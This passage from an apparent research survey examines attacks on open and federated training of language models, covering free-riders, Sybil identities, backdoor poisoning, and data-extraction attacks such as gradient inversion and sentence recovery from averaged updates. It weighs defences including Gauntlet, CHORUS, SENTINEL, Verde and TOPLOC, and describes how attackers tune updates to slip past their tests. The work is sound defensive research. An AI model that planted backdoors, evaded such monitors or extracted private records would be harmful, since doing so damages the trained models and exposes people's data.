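Participants who only want to be paid have no reason to harm the model, but they can still waste the run's money. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model, let anyone join and paid participants in cryptocurrency. Each round combined the updates of the 15 highest-scoring nodes. Every node could read the others' updates, so a free-rider could copy one and submit it before the deadline. One person could also register several times and send the same update under each name. If 5 of the 15 updates were copies, the run would pay for 15 nodes but learn from the data of only 10.

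The run's scoring system, Gauntlet, is designed to detect such copying, but Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that one harmful update could still reach the model before the sender's score drops. Honest participants can also cause problems if they make mistakes when changing their software to earn more.

Free-riding also affects networks that sell inference. *Trust, but verify* (2025) notes that a node in a network such as Gaia could advertise one model and run another, presumably one that needs less compute. More than 1,000 nodes may offer what is supposed to be the same model.

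The use of many fake identities, known as a Sybil attack, can be a cheap way to damage a model. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) found this in *Fake or Compromised?* when they attacked an image classifier with ten classes. The run had 1,000 nodes. Each round used 25 of them, chosen at random, and the coordinator combined their updates with the median instead of the average. In the table, attackers make up 20 per cent of all participants. The prices assume that control of a hijacked device costs $1 and that one device in 100 has the right app and real data.

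| Real participants taken over | Fake participants | Cost | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 251 | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 | 249 | $250 | 13.3% |
| 5 | 244 | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 | 0 | $20,000 | 10.6% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent. The fake participants did much more damage once the attacker had one real participant's data, because they could generate similar data and send more convincing updates. Taking the median protects a run only while most of the values are honest and reasonably alike. Here the attackers were a minority, but the honest nodes held very different data, which probably made false updates harder to distinguish from honest ones.

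### Are such attackers realistic?

The best-known challenge to this literature is *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), which pointed out that published attacks assumed control of up to 25 per cent of participants. For a keyboard like Gboard, with about a billion installations, that means 250 million phones. The researchers thought an attacker could realistically poison the data on at most 0.1 per cent of devices, or alter the updates of at most 0.01 per cent. Even 0.01 per cent of Gboard's users is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at the researchers' price of $25 each, not counting the work of hiding them from security software.

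Random selection also protects a large federation. If 3 phones out of 34,000 are malicious and each round uses 50 phones chosen at random, a malicious phone takes part in about one round in 230. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that a simple limit on the size of each update then kept the accuracy loss below 1 percentage point.

Their claim that plain averaging is also highly robust is harder to accept. When attackers altered the updates of 0.01 per cent of participants, accuracy fell from 86.6 to 82.9 per cent on one image task and from 85.4 to 76.4 per cent on shopping records. For handwritten characters, the drop is 10 points in the paper's introduction but about 2 in its results section.

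The researchers found that poisoned data had no effect in federations of companies. They didn't test altered updates, arguing that banks and hospitals have contracts and professionally maintained software, so an attacker is unlikely to be able to tamper with the updates. They also left out backdoors and looked only at attacks that lower overall accuracy.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested backdoor attacks under similar constraints. They simulated 100 participants with unequal data, devices and connections, made 1 to 10 per cent of them malicious, and chose 10 participants at random per round. They also barred attackers from inflating their updates. Many attacks that were almost perfect in idealised tests became unreliable, especially on tables of records. One attack on shopping records reached a high success rate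 only when the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed, which an operator would notice. On images and text, however, several attacks still succeeded most of the time.

Random selection again explains much of the difference. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 participants to be 99 per cent certain of getting at least 4 of the 10 places in a round. They tested no defences, arguing that real systems rarely use them. Of the 14 federated learning platforms they surveyed, 11 offered no protection against poisoning.

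### What carries over to open runs

Several of the assumptions that make poisoning look unlikely on phones fail when strangers train a model over the internet.

| | Phones in a large company's app | Open run such as Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes per round | Hundreds, out of up to billions | Up to 20 |
| One attacker's share of a round | Usually zero | 5% |
| How nodes get chosen | At random | By score |
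| Fake identities | Assumed to be blocked by the company | Anyone can register |
| Cost of taking part | About $25 per phone | About $50 an hour for a full node |

Selection by score removes the main protection that Shejwalkar and colleagues relied on, because an attacker whose updates look useful can take part in every round. Limits on the size of updates can still be used, and *Covenant-72B* reports scaling each update against the group's median so that no participant could dominate. But Shejwalkar and colleagues' data-poisoning attacks started to work against a size limit when attackers made up about 10 per cent of participants, which would be two nodes in a run of 20.

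Suspicious updates are easier to spot in open runs than in federated learning, because the nodes usually share one pool of text, so honest updates resemble each other. In federated learning, a strange update from a hospital may only reflect unusual patients. Runs that approve participants in advance, as INTELLECT-1 did, are more like a federation of companies, because the organisers know whom to hold responsible.

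The cost of hardware also discourages attackers, though less than it might seem, because a free-rider can copy other nodes' updates instead of training. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that anyone who controlled a huge number of phones could make more money from stolen passwords or advertising fraud than from spoiling a keyboard. Similarly, someone who wants a backdoor in a language model can post poisoned text on the public web instead of renting eight B200s. This is cheap, but developers might not collect the text, whereas a participant in the run can be sure that their updates at least reach the people who select them. Free-riders have the plainest motive, because they get paid for every round in which they aren't caught.

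## How can dishonest contributions be detected or limited?

An organiser who cannot keep dishonest participants out of a training run can still limit the damage they do. The organiser can combine updates so that no single one has much influence, score each contribution before using it, or check that participants did the work they claim.

### Replacing the plain average

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that reduces the effect of extreme values. In the simplest version, the coordinator caps the length, or norm, of each update (the square root of the sum of its squared values) by scaling down any update that exceeds the limit. An attacker can still influence the result, but by no more than their share of the nodes times the limit.

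Other rules treat each parameter separately. *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee* (2021) defines two of them ("Byzantine" is the usual term for nodes that may send anything at all). The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value that the nodes propose for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops a share *b* of the values at the top and the same share at the bottom, then averages the set *U* that remains:

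$$\text{trimmed mean} = \frac{1}{(1-2b)K}\sum_{i \in U} x_i, \qquad 0 \le b < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Krum, a rule from 2017, keeps one node's whole update and discards the rest. For each update *uᵢ*, the coordinator adds up the squared distances to its nearest neighbours, *Nᵢ*, and keeps the update with the smallest total:

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

For a run to withstand *f* dishonest nodes, *Nᵢ* must contain the *K* − *f* − 2 closest updates, and *K* must be larger than 2*f* + 2. A run with 20 nodes can therefore withstand up to 8.

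The table applies these rules to the earlier example, in which four honest nodes send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 and an attacker sends 50. With *f* = 1, the Krum total is 0.01 for each update of 1.0, 0.02 each for 1.1 and 0.9, and almost 4,800 for 50.

| Rule | Result | Dishonest nodes tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.8 | None |
| Norm limit of 1.5 | 1.1 | Any number, but the error grows with each one |
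| Median | 1.0 | 2 of 5; in general, just under half |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 1.03 | 1 of 5; in general, as many as it drops at each end |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1 of 5; just under half in large runs |

Tolerating dishonest nodes does not mean that they have no effect. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) shows that with *K* nodes, *n* examples per node and a dishonest share *α*, the error of the trimmed mean grows roughly in proportion to

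$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nK}}$$

With 100 nodes, 10,000 examples each and 10 per cent of nodes dishonest, the sampling error and the error added by dishonest nodes are both 0.001, so the attackers double the total. Increasing the number of nodes to 10,000 cuts the sampling error to a tenth but leaves the attackers' contribution unchanged, because they can still hide within the natural spread of honest values. Only more data per node narrows that spread.

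These rules also work poorly with methods that save bandwidth. Nodes can sum updates around a ring, but computing a median requires every node's value for every parameter. Sparse updates make the median useless. Covenant-72B's nodes sent only 1.6 per cent of their values, so for most parameters nearly all of the 20 nodes sent nothing, and the median would be zero.

### When honest updates differ

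Robust aggregation relies on honest updates being similar. In the example, they are so close that the median stays at 1.0 whatever the attacker sends. Suppose instead that four honest hospitals with very different patients send 0, 0.5, 2.5 and 3.0, which average 1.5. An attacker can now put the median anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5. If it sends 2.5, the median becomes 2.5, and its value is indistinguishable from the third hospital's.

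Rules such as the median can also do harm when nobody is cheating. Suppose five honest hospitals send updates of 0, 0, 0, 4 and 4 because two of them treat a condition that the others never see. The average is 1.6, but the median is 0, so the model learns nothing about the condition, which may have been the reason for including those two hospitals.

Biswas and colleagues measured this problem in their 16-node network, where the nodes held different kinds of instructions and each had three neighbours. They adapted AlignIns, a method that rejects adapters whose direction or signs deviate from the others. It rejected 34 to 37 per cent of honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's. Its threshold is so tight that it rejects at least one adapter in almost every round, even when all are honest, and with three neighbours, one rejection removes a third of the adapters received. Even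 when they compared all 16 adapters in the first round, the method rejected almost half of the honest ones.

### Gauntlet: does the update improve the model?

Gauntlet, the scoring system behind Covenant-72B and the earlier 1.2-billion-parameter run, measures what an update does to the model instead of how it compares with other updates. A trusted participant called a validator computes the model's loss, *L*, on some text *D* before and after applying the update, *Δ*, with a small step size, *η*:

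$$\text{score}(\Delta, D) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \eta\Delta,\, D)$$

If the loss on random text falls from 3.00 to 2.97, the score is 0.03, and if it rises to 3.20, the score is −0.20. The step has to be smaller than in training because one node's update is noisier than the average of many, and a large step can make even a good update look harmful.

Scores vary a lot from round to round, and in the smaller run the validators could compare only five participants per round. Lidin and colleagues therefore rank participants within each round and use the ranks to update a long-term rating, similar to a chess rating.

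To catch copying, the system gives each participant their own text to train on, and the validator computes the score on that text as well. An update should lower the loss most on the text it was trained on. Suppose the loss on the assigned text falls from 3.00 to 2.95. The score there is 0.05, higher than the 0.03 on random text, so the participant passes. A copied update was trained on someone else's text, so it lowers the loss about equally on both texts, and the copier passes only about half the time. The validator keeps a running average of +1 for each pass and −1 for each failure, and multiplies it by the rating. A habitual copier's average stays near zero, and so does their final score.

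Checks that need less compute cover more participants. The validator confirms that an update arrived on time and in the right format, and compares a few of the participant's parameters with its own. In the smaller run, every parameter moved by exactly one learning rate per round, so dividing the difference between the two copies by the learning rate gives roughly the number of steps the participant's copy is off. A difference of more than three steps counts as a failure. Each failure cuts the running average by a quarter, so five in a row reduce it to less than a quarter of its original value.

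In the smaller run, nodes scaled all updates to the same length before averaging them, a variant of the size limit that *Covenant-72B* describes. Lidin and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the influence of bad participants and did not slow training in simulations where everyone cooperated. They justify the scaling by assuming that participants draw similar data, so honest updates should be about equally long. That assumption would not hold for hospitals, whose data differ.

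Gauntlet lets participants choose their methods. Someone who processes extra text or tunes their software better can earn more, whereas a system that checks for an exact computation would reject any departure from it. But the test measures only loss on ordinary text, which a backdoor barely affects. Gauntlet also needs honest validators. They put down deposits, and the system combines their scores to set rewards, but in the smaller run the validator with the largest deposit chose which 15 updates counted.

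### CHORUS: does the adapter hide a refusal?

CHORUS, a defence Biswas and colleagues published in September 2026, checks adapters for backdoors directly. The nodes do not know the attacker's trigger word, so each node prompts the adapters it receives and shares its findings on each adapter with the other nodes that received it. The nodes apply two tests and reject any adapter that fails either.

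In the first test, a node writes a prompt containing two ordinary requests with answers, a third request that includes an arbitrary word such as "Placid" and is refused, and a new request that includes the same word. An adapter with a refusal backdoor has already learned to refuse when an odd word appears, so it copies the refusal much more readily than a clean adapter. In one trial with "Placid", the attacker's adapter refused 53 per cent of such requests, while clean adapters refused 10 to 13 per cent. A node flags an adapter that refuses more than 25 per cent of 30 prompts, and the nodes that received the adapter reject it by majority vote.

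This test weakens over time, because examples have less effect on an adapter that has fully memorised its real trigger. The second test uses that memorisation. The nodes collect refusal phrases that the adapter produces without being shown any, then measure how much more likely each phrase becomes when it appears as an example in the prompt. The likelihood rises a lot in a clean adapter but barely changes in one that has memorised the phrase. In one case, the phrase's average log-probability per token rose by 1.07 in the receiver's own adapter and fell by 0.08 in the attacker's, a ratio of −0.07. In all the 16-node tests, attackers' ratios were at most 0.024 and honest nodes' ratios were at least 0.110, so the researchers set the limit at 0.1.

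In the main test, each method alone missed 8 to 10 per cent of the attacker's adapters, but together they missed none. Backdoor success among the attacker's neighbours fell from 48–63 per cent to at most 2.2 per cent, within 0.6 percentage points of the result for a defence given the attacker's identity. CHORUS rejected at most 4.7 per cent of honest adapters. The messages add 404 bytes to an 80-megabyte adapter, but generating all the test answers made a run take 3.0 to 4.1 times as long.

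The experiments used up to three attackers among 16 nodes, and no honest node had more than one attacker as a neighbour. The vote requires an honest majority among each node's neighbours. A more serious limit is that both tests look for refusals. Detecting a backdoor that inserted insecure code would require different test prompts, and the defender would have to guess what behaviour to look for.

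### SENTINEL: does a pipeline message look normal?

Pipeline nodes pass on activations instead of averaging them, so they need a different defence. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes trusted verifier machines between the stages, through which all messages pass. For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average, *m*, of the activations, with *h̄* as the current average across the stage's nodes:

$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,\bar{h}_t$$

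The verifier keeps a similar running average for the gradients that travel back. It uses four measures of how far each new message lies from the average, including the share of values whose sign has flipped, and sets its limits from the normal spread of recent messages. A node that exceeds a limit five times is banned, though the count falls after 100 clean steps. When a verifier flags a message, it warns the later stages so that they do not blame honest nodes for errors passed on to those nodes.

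The method needs 1,000 training steps with only honest nodes to learn what is normal. The organisers must also run the first and last stages. Verifiers need no AI chips. At the cloud prices in the paper, a verifier costs $0.15 an hour and a worker costs $1.21, so the 32 verifiers that checked 128 workers in one test would add about 3 per cent to the cost.

The researchers tried more than 75 attack set-ups and report F1 scores above 90 per cent. F1 combines precision, the share of banned nodes that were malicious, with recall, the share of malicious nodes that were banned. Scores were lower in harder cases. F1 was 87 to 90 per cent when 37.5 per cent of the nodes used a mixture of attacks, and 80 per cent with a 4-billion-parameter model. In one test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, where attackers sent old activations, precision was only 37.5 per cent, so five of every eight banned nodes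 were honest.

SENTINEL completely failed to detect four attacks on the gradients, which raised the final loss by 2 to 4.5 per cent. The paper treats this harm as limited. That is fair compared with the attacks SENTINEL stopped, since nodes that sent zeros as activations tripled the loss of an unprotected run. But 4.5 per cent is not trivial, as it exceeds the 2.4 per cent penalty that the DiLoCo formula gives for splitting a run among eight nodes.

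SENTINEL also assumes that fewer than half the nodes in every stage are malicious. Random assignment reliably achieves this only if the stages are large. For a 16-stage pipeline with 100 nodes per stage, the paper's formula guarantees it with at least 99 per cent probability if no more than about 31 per cent of all nodes are malicious. The formula gives no guarantee for 8 nodes per stage, the size used in the paper's main experiments, although an honest majority may still be likely when attackers are few.

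### Attackers who know the test

An attacker who understands a defence can keep each change within its limits and spread the damage over many rounds. They can also target behaviour that the test does not measure, or earn a good rating through honest contributions before attacking. Choosing test data at random helps against the simplest tricks. Gauntlet's participants do not know which random text the validator will use, and CHORUS nodes draw their prompts from private examples.

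CHORUS and SENTINEL were both tested against attackers who knew part or all of the method. Biswas and colleagues trained an attacker's adapter to answer normally in the first test. By round 15 it passed that test, but the second still caught it. They did not report an attacker trained against both tests. SENTINEL caught every attacker who kept their own copy of the running average and drifted slowly away from it. These results are encouraging, but they cover only attacks the designers thought of. SENTINEL's convergence proof allows undetected attackers to shift the final model by an amount proportional to the detection limit, and the paper does not cover backdoors. Its running average might adapt to a gradual backdoor, like the one Ersoy and colleagues planted from one pipeline stage, and miss it.

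### Repeating some of the work

Organisers can also check the computation itself, most directly by giving every task to two nodes and comparing the answers. In *SENTINEL*'s tests, this caught every attack but halved the training speed, from about 13,000 tokens per second to 6,500.

Checking a random sample is cheaper. If validators repeat a share *q* of the tasks, they catch a participant who fakes *k* of them with probability

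$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

If a random 5 per cent of tasks are checked, someone who fakes 50 tasks has a 92 per cent chance of being caught, but someone who fakes only one has a 5 per cent chance. Sampling therefore works well against free-riders, who have to cheat repeatedly to save much money. It is weak against saboteurs, because some attacks on a pipeline do their damage within a few steps.

Both approaches have the problem that honest nodes often get slightly different results. Computers round after each addition, so the order matters. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from the left gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A chip adds thousands of products in parallel, and different chips group them differently, so two honest nodes can finish with different models.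 A checker who expects identical results would then accuse one of them of cheating. Researchers have dealt with this either by making chips produce identical results or by accepting small differences.

### Verde: finding the first wrong step

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes software that fixes the order of every addition that affects the result, so that different chips produce the same bits. Two or more providers run the same job and each send a hash of the final model, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the model does. If the hashes match, the client accepts the result. If they differ, a referee identifies who is wrong without repeating the whole job.

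Suppose the job has 8,000 training steps and each provider saves 20 evenly spaced checkpoints.

1. The referee compares the hashes of the checkpoints and finds the first pair that differs. This narrows the dispute to 400 steps.
2. The providers rerun those steps with 20 new checkpoints, which narrows it to 20 steps. Another round narrows it to a single step.
3. The providers send hashes for every operation in that step, and the referee finds the first one where they disagree.
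4. If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee repeats that one operation, such as a matrix multiplication.

The providers repeat 421 steps in all, or about 5 per cent of the job. The referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model, so an ordinary client can fill that role. The referee accepts the correct result as long as one provider is honest, even if several others collude. If all the providers are dishonest, it accepts a wrong result.

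Fixing the order of additions slows the chip by preventing it from working in whatever order is fastest. Training a 1-billion-parameter model took 67 per cent longer on an A100, and fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model took 126 per cent longer. Since at least two providers do the job, the total is about 3.3 to 4.5 times the ordinary computation. The software also handled only 32-bit arithmetic on a single chip, while Covenant-72B's nodes each had at least eight chips working together.

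Cryptographic proofs would remove the need for a second provider, but Arun and colleagues estimate that they take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original work. One proof of a single training step for a 125-million-parameter model took about 15 minutes. Hardware that certifies which software it is running adds less computation, but participants have to trust the manufacturer.

### TOPLOC: checking which model produced a text

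Accepting small differences works well for inference. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that INTELLECT-2 used to check its volunteers' attempts. At every 32nd token, a worker records the 128 largest activations in the last layer and packs them into a 258-byte proof. Storing all the activations for 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes. The largest values are the most useful because rounding affects them least.

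A validator then runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the values. This takes only one pass because the whole text already exists, so it can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text.

The comparison allows for rounding. Computers store a number as significant digits and an exponent, as in 6.02 × 10²³. The validator accepts a proof if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the significant digits are close. The table shows how well that limit separates honest from dishonest work.

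| What the worker did | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Ran the right model on other chips or with other software | At most 28 |
| Secretly added instructions to the prompt | At least 67 |
| Ran a different model | At least 125 |

TOPLOC had no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues list changes that are harder to detect, such as slight further training or rounding the model's numbers to 8 bits instead of 16. A worker could also generate the text with a smaller model and use the required model only to produce the proof.

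INTELLECT-2's validators had a separate check for text generated by the wrong model. A model mostly samples tokens it considers likely, so text from another model contains unusually many tokens that the right model considers very unlikely. The validators also checked that workers had not cut their answers short to save computing. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, making the proofs slowed workers by only about 1 per cent, and validators usually finished checking within a minute because they tested random samples.

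TOPLOC can show that a worker generated an answer with the right model, but not that a node computed its training update honestly.

### Deposits and rewards

Catching a cheat does little good if they can rejoin under a new name for free. Some runs therefore require a deposit. In INTELLECT-2, a worker whose file failed the checks lost money and their place in the run.

The size of the deposit can make up for infrequent checks. If faking a task saves a worker *s* in computing costs and validators check a share *q* of tasks, cheating loses money on average when the deposit, *D*, satisfies

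$$q \times D > s$$

If each faked task saves $1 and validators check 5 per cent of tasks, the deposit must exceed $20 to make cheating unprofitable. Checking 20 per cent lowers that to $5 but quadruples the cost of checking. Large deposits also keep out some of the volunteers an open run is meant to attract.

False alarms become more serious once they cost people money. INTELLECT-2's workers checked a fingerprint of their downloaded weights so that they would not be punished for a damaged copy. In SENTINEL's worst result, most of the banned nodes were honest. Confiscating deposits with that level of error would do more to drive out honest participants than to deter attackers.

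Rewards can also discourage fake identities. Gauntlet subtracts the lowest score in the run from each participant's score and squares the result before dividing up the money. If one node with a score of 10 splits its chips among ten identities that score 1 each, its total weight falls from 100 to 10. The formula favours people who already own a lot of hardware, which is in tension with the aim of letting anyone take part.

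The threat of losing a deposit deters participants who joined to earn money. A saboteur may be willing to lose the deposit to carry out an attack, and gets it back if tests don't find the backdoor.

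## What can model updates reveal about private data?

A node that does its work honestly passes every check but can still study the messages it receives. In federated learning, the coordinator sees the nodes' updates and every node sees the combined model. In a pipeline, each node sees its neighbour's activations. Researchers call a party honest but curious if it follows the protocol and only analyses these messages. A malicious party also changes the model or the protocol so that the messages reveal more.

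### Dividing one gradient by another

In the simplest case, the attacker does not have to guess anything. A neuron in a model's first layer multiplies the input *x* by its weights *w* and adds a bias *b*, so its output is *z* = *w·x* + *b*. If *δ* is the rate at which the error *L* changes with *z*, then for a single example

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \delta x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{\partial L / \partial w}{\partial L / \partial b}$$

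The update contains both gradients, and dividing one by the other returns the input exactly, as long as *δ* is not zero.

Suppose a hospital trains on one patient, aged 54, with a blood pressure of 130 and diabetes (recorded as 1). If *δ* is 0.02, the weight gradient is (1.08, 2.60, 0.02) and the bias gradient is 0.02. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the patient's record, (54, 130, 1). If the hospital adds a second patient, (30, 110, 0), with a *δ* of 0.06, the summed gradients are (2.88, 9.20, 0.02) and 0.08. Dividing now gives (36, 115, 0.25), a weighted average of the two records that matches neither patient.

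Many models use ReLU neurons, which output zero unless their input *z* is positive. A patient's record that leaves a neuron at zero adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. So if only one record in a batch activates a neuron, that neuron's gradient reveals the record, even if the batch is large.

### Searching for an input that matches

In most models the attacker cannot simply divide, and has to search. Zhu and colleagues introduced this method, gradient inversion, in 2019. The attacker starts with random noise, computes the gradient that the noise would produce, and adjusts the noise thousands of times until its gradient resembles the one the node sent, *g*. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, write the search as

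$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x'} \lVert \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x') - g \rVert^2$$

Later versions compare the directions of the two gradients and favour smooth images, since real photographs contain little random speckle. The search fails if many different inputs produce nearly the same gradient.

### Can a server rebuild photographs?

Ren and Zhang, who propose a defence against gradient inversion attacks, write that these attacks rebuild training examples with "remarkable fidelity". Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, conclude that an honest-but-curious server is unlikely to do this with modern image models. Their tests strongly favoured the attacker. Each update came from one image and one training step, the attacker knew the image's label, and the researchers chose images that seemed easy to recover.

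Attacks on five modern models trained on 224 by 224 pixel photographs recovered at most faint traces of colour from four of them. The attack on the fifth, Swin-T, recovered coarse shapes, but adding a second image to the batch reduced the result almost to noise. Three object-detection models also resisted attack when trained in the usual way.

A failed attack may only mean that the attacker searched badly. To check, Valadi and colleagues moved from noise towards the real image in small steps and compared each step with ten random ones of the same size. For the three detectors, at least one random step matched the gradient better than the step towards the real image 88 to 97 per cent of the time, so matching the gradient did not guide the search towards that image. The test did not work on the large photographs, so the only evidence there is that the attacks failed.

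Small design choices affected how much a model leaked. Two versions of ResNet-18, an older image model, differ mainly in whether each block normalises its values before or after its main computation, but only the first version leaked recognisable images. Swin-T and its successor also leaked clearly once the researchers had adapted them to images of 32 by 32 pixels.

Valadi and colleagues' conclusion does not cover attackers who already have a model of what the private images look like, and they note that one such attack rebuilt 224-pixel images. They also warn that medical imaging often uses small models and low resolution, like the set-ups that leaked. They tested only one target image in each setting, and several of them work for Scaleout Systems, which makes federated learning software. Their finding is convincing for a large standard model with ordinary batches, but a hospital training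 a small model on scans should not rely on it.

Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the weights could expose patients' information, and the project was not extended. The project used tables of patient data, so experiments on photographs cannot show whether the regulator was too cautious.

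### Do local steps protect the data?

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, found that training images are harder to recover from gradients when batches are larger, resolution is higher or models are more complicated. One image was harder to recover from a ResNet-50 than 64 images from the smaller ResNet-18. Trained models leaked less than untrained ones because their gradients for different images are more similar.

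They also argue that federated averaging itself resists gradient inversion, because the server receives only the combined result of many local steps. The table gives their similarity scores for small images in batches of 16, where 1 means identical to the original.

| Local passes through the data | Server knows the training settings | Server guesses the settings | Server ignores the local steps |
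|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

The protection depends mostly on the server not knowing the batch size, learning rate and number of passes. The coordinator usually chooses these settings, so the first column is the relevant one, and in that column five passes protect the images no better than one. Guo and colleagues still consider those reconstructions poor, but the search method, rather than local training, seems to limit their quality.

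### A server that alters the model

A malicious server can avoid the search by making the simple division work. Robbing the Fed, a 2022 attack, does this by inserting an extra layer at the front of the model. With 1,000 neurons in that layer, Guo and colleagues recovered at least 60 of 64 images at every batch size they tried, but they consider the attack impractical because a node can easily notice the extra layer.

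*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a server can recover records by changing the model's weights but not its structure. The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias, so each neuron responds to records above a different threshold. In the two-patient example, suppose neuron A responds to both patients and neuron B only to the second. Subtracting B's gradients from A's leaves a weight gradient of (1.08, 2.60, 0.02) and a bias gradient of 0.02, and dividing the first by the second gives the first patient's record. The server also sets the later layers so that the second patient's contributions cancel exactly in the subtraction.

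The attacking server must still find out whether one record or several lie between two thresholds. In the next round, it changes the final layer's weights and probes the same gap again. If the gap holds one record, the new list of numbers is a multiple of the old one. If it holds several, the change alters their proportions in the mixture, and the new list is no longer a multiple of the old one. The server can therefore confirm which results are real records. This matters for tables because a false record can look as plausible as a true one, whereas a garbled photograph is easy to recognise.

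In a test with 2,048 census income records, the attack recovered every record in 11 rounds and produced no false ones. The best earlier attack needed 20 rounds. After four rounds, it had found nearly 1,000 real records mixed with about 430 false ones, and the attacker could not tell which were real.

Diana and colleagues attacked a small network of three fully connected layers, and the node sent one gradient for its whole data set in each round. They also assumed that nodes never inspect the weights they receive, although a node that did would find that all 1,000 neurons in the first layer had identical weights. Even so, a large batch offers little protection against a server if nodes don't check the weights it sends.

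### Why text leaks more easily

Tokens come from a fixed list, so an attacker can test each guess exactly. The gradients of an attention layer, the part of a language model that relates tokens to each other, are weighted sums of the vectors that represent the tokens. If a batch contains fewer tokens than the model's width (the length of these vectors), the gradients span only part of the vector space, and the attacker can discard any token whose vector falls outside that part.

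An earlier attack, DAGER, used a yes-or-no test for each token, so a little noise in the gradients made it fail. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) searches for the closest match instead. With mild noise, it still scored above 70 per cent on a measure of word overlap. The attack assumes an honest-but-curious server that sees each node's gradient separately.

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) shows that another participant can recover sentences from the average alone.

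1. The attacker subtracts the new shared model from the old one to get the average gradient, then removes their own contribution.
2. They list the tokens that the other nodes used. In many models, a token's row in the input table has a gradient only if the token appeared in the text.
3. They build candidate sentences from these tokens, using the gradient and the model's own sense of what reads naturally.
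4. They keep a sentence if its gradient shows up in the average with a consistent strength.
5. They subtract the gradients of the recovered sentences, which makes the others easier to find, and search again.

In the main test, four nodes each trained on 32 short sentences, or up to 2,048 tokens in all, using a model of width 768. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences word for word, and repeating the search raised that to 100, with no false recoveries. Three earlier attacks, including DAGER and *SOMP* (2026), which was designed for larger batches, recovered no complete sentence in any of the study's settings.

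Recovery fell to about 42 per cent when the average covered 512 sentences and approached zero as it covered more. The headline claim of 100 per cent precision also fails for longer passages, since a third of the sentences the attack accepted at 96 tokens were wrong. The full method works only on certain model designs, such as Pythia and GPT-J, and it failed at every level of added noise the researchers tried.

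Five hospitals that each trained on 100 notes of 500 tokens would contribute 250,000 tokens, about 60 times the width of a model 4,096 wide. That is probably far too many for the attack to work. Small batches of short messages are at much greater risk. Secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server, would not protect them because the attacker needs only the average update.

### Was this person's record used?

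In a membership attack, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that a patient's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Models usually make smaller errors on examples they trained on, so an unusually small error suggests that the record was included. *United We Defend* (2026) describes attacks that track the model's error on a record over many rounds, which gives the attacker more evidence than the finished model would.

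An attacker who takes part in training can also use gradient ascent, sending an update that makes the model worse on the target record. If another node holds that record, its next updates will tend to undo the damage. *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) compares such attacks on Texas100, a set of hospital discharge records, and proposes a stronger one, FedPoisonMIA. The table shows the share of correct answers. Blind guessing would score about half if members and non-members were equally common.

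| Attack | Nodes' updates averaged | Median of updates |
|---|---|---|
| Passive observation | 64% | 58% |
| Gradient ascent | 83% | 82% |
| FedPoisonMIA | 90% | 91% |

Passive observation is wrong more than a third of the time, and the strongest attack is wrong about a tenth of the time. Taking the median limits many poisoning attacks but hardly affects the active attacks.

An attack that is 90 per cent accurate is less useful to an attacker who tests many people, few of whom were in the training data. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people were in the data and the attack is right 90 per cent of the time for members and non-members alike. It correctly identifies 90 members but also labels 990 non-members as members, so only one in 12 of its positive results is correct. An attacker who already suspects that a particular person was in the data learns much more from the same attack.

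Membership attacks work best when a model is trained on few examples and memorises them. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) reports attacks on models from a challenge run by NIST, the US standards agency. Four nodes had trained on soybean genomes with 125,767 gene variants each. The attacker was the server, helped by one dishonest node, and had at most 95 candidate records per node.

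The attack combined seven classifiers with the model's error on each record. It was 90.8 per cent accurate on the dishonest node's records, which the attacker used to develop the method. This figure probably overstates how well the attack works, because most of those records were likely not in the training data, and guessing that none were would also have scored well. The attack still ranked first in the challenge, both on unprotected models and on models with weak differential privacy, which adds noise during training.

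### What do the data have in common?

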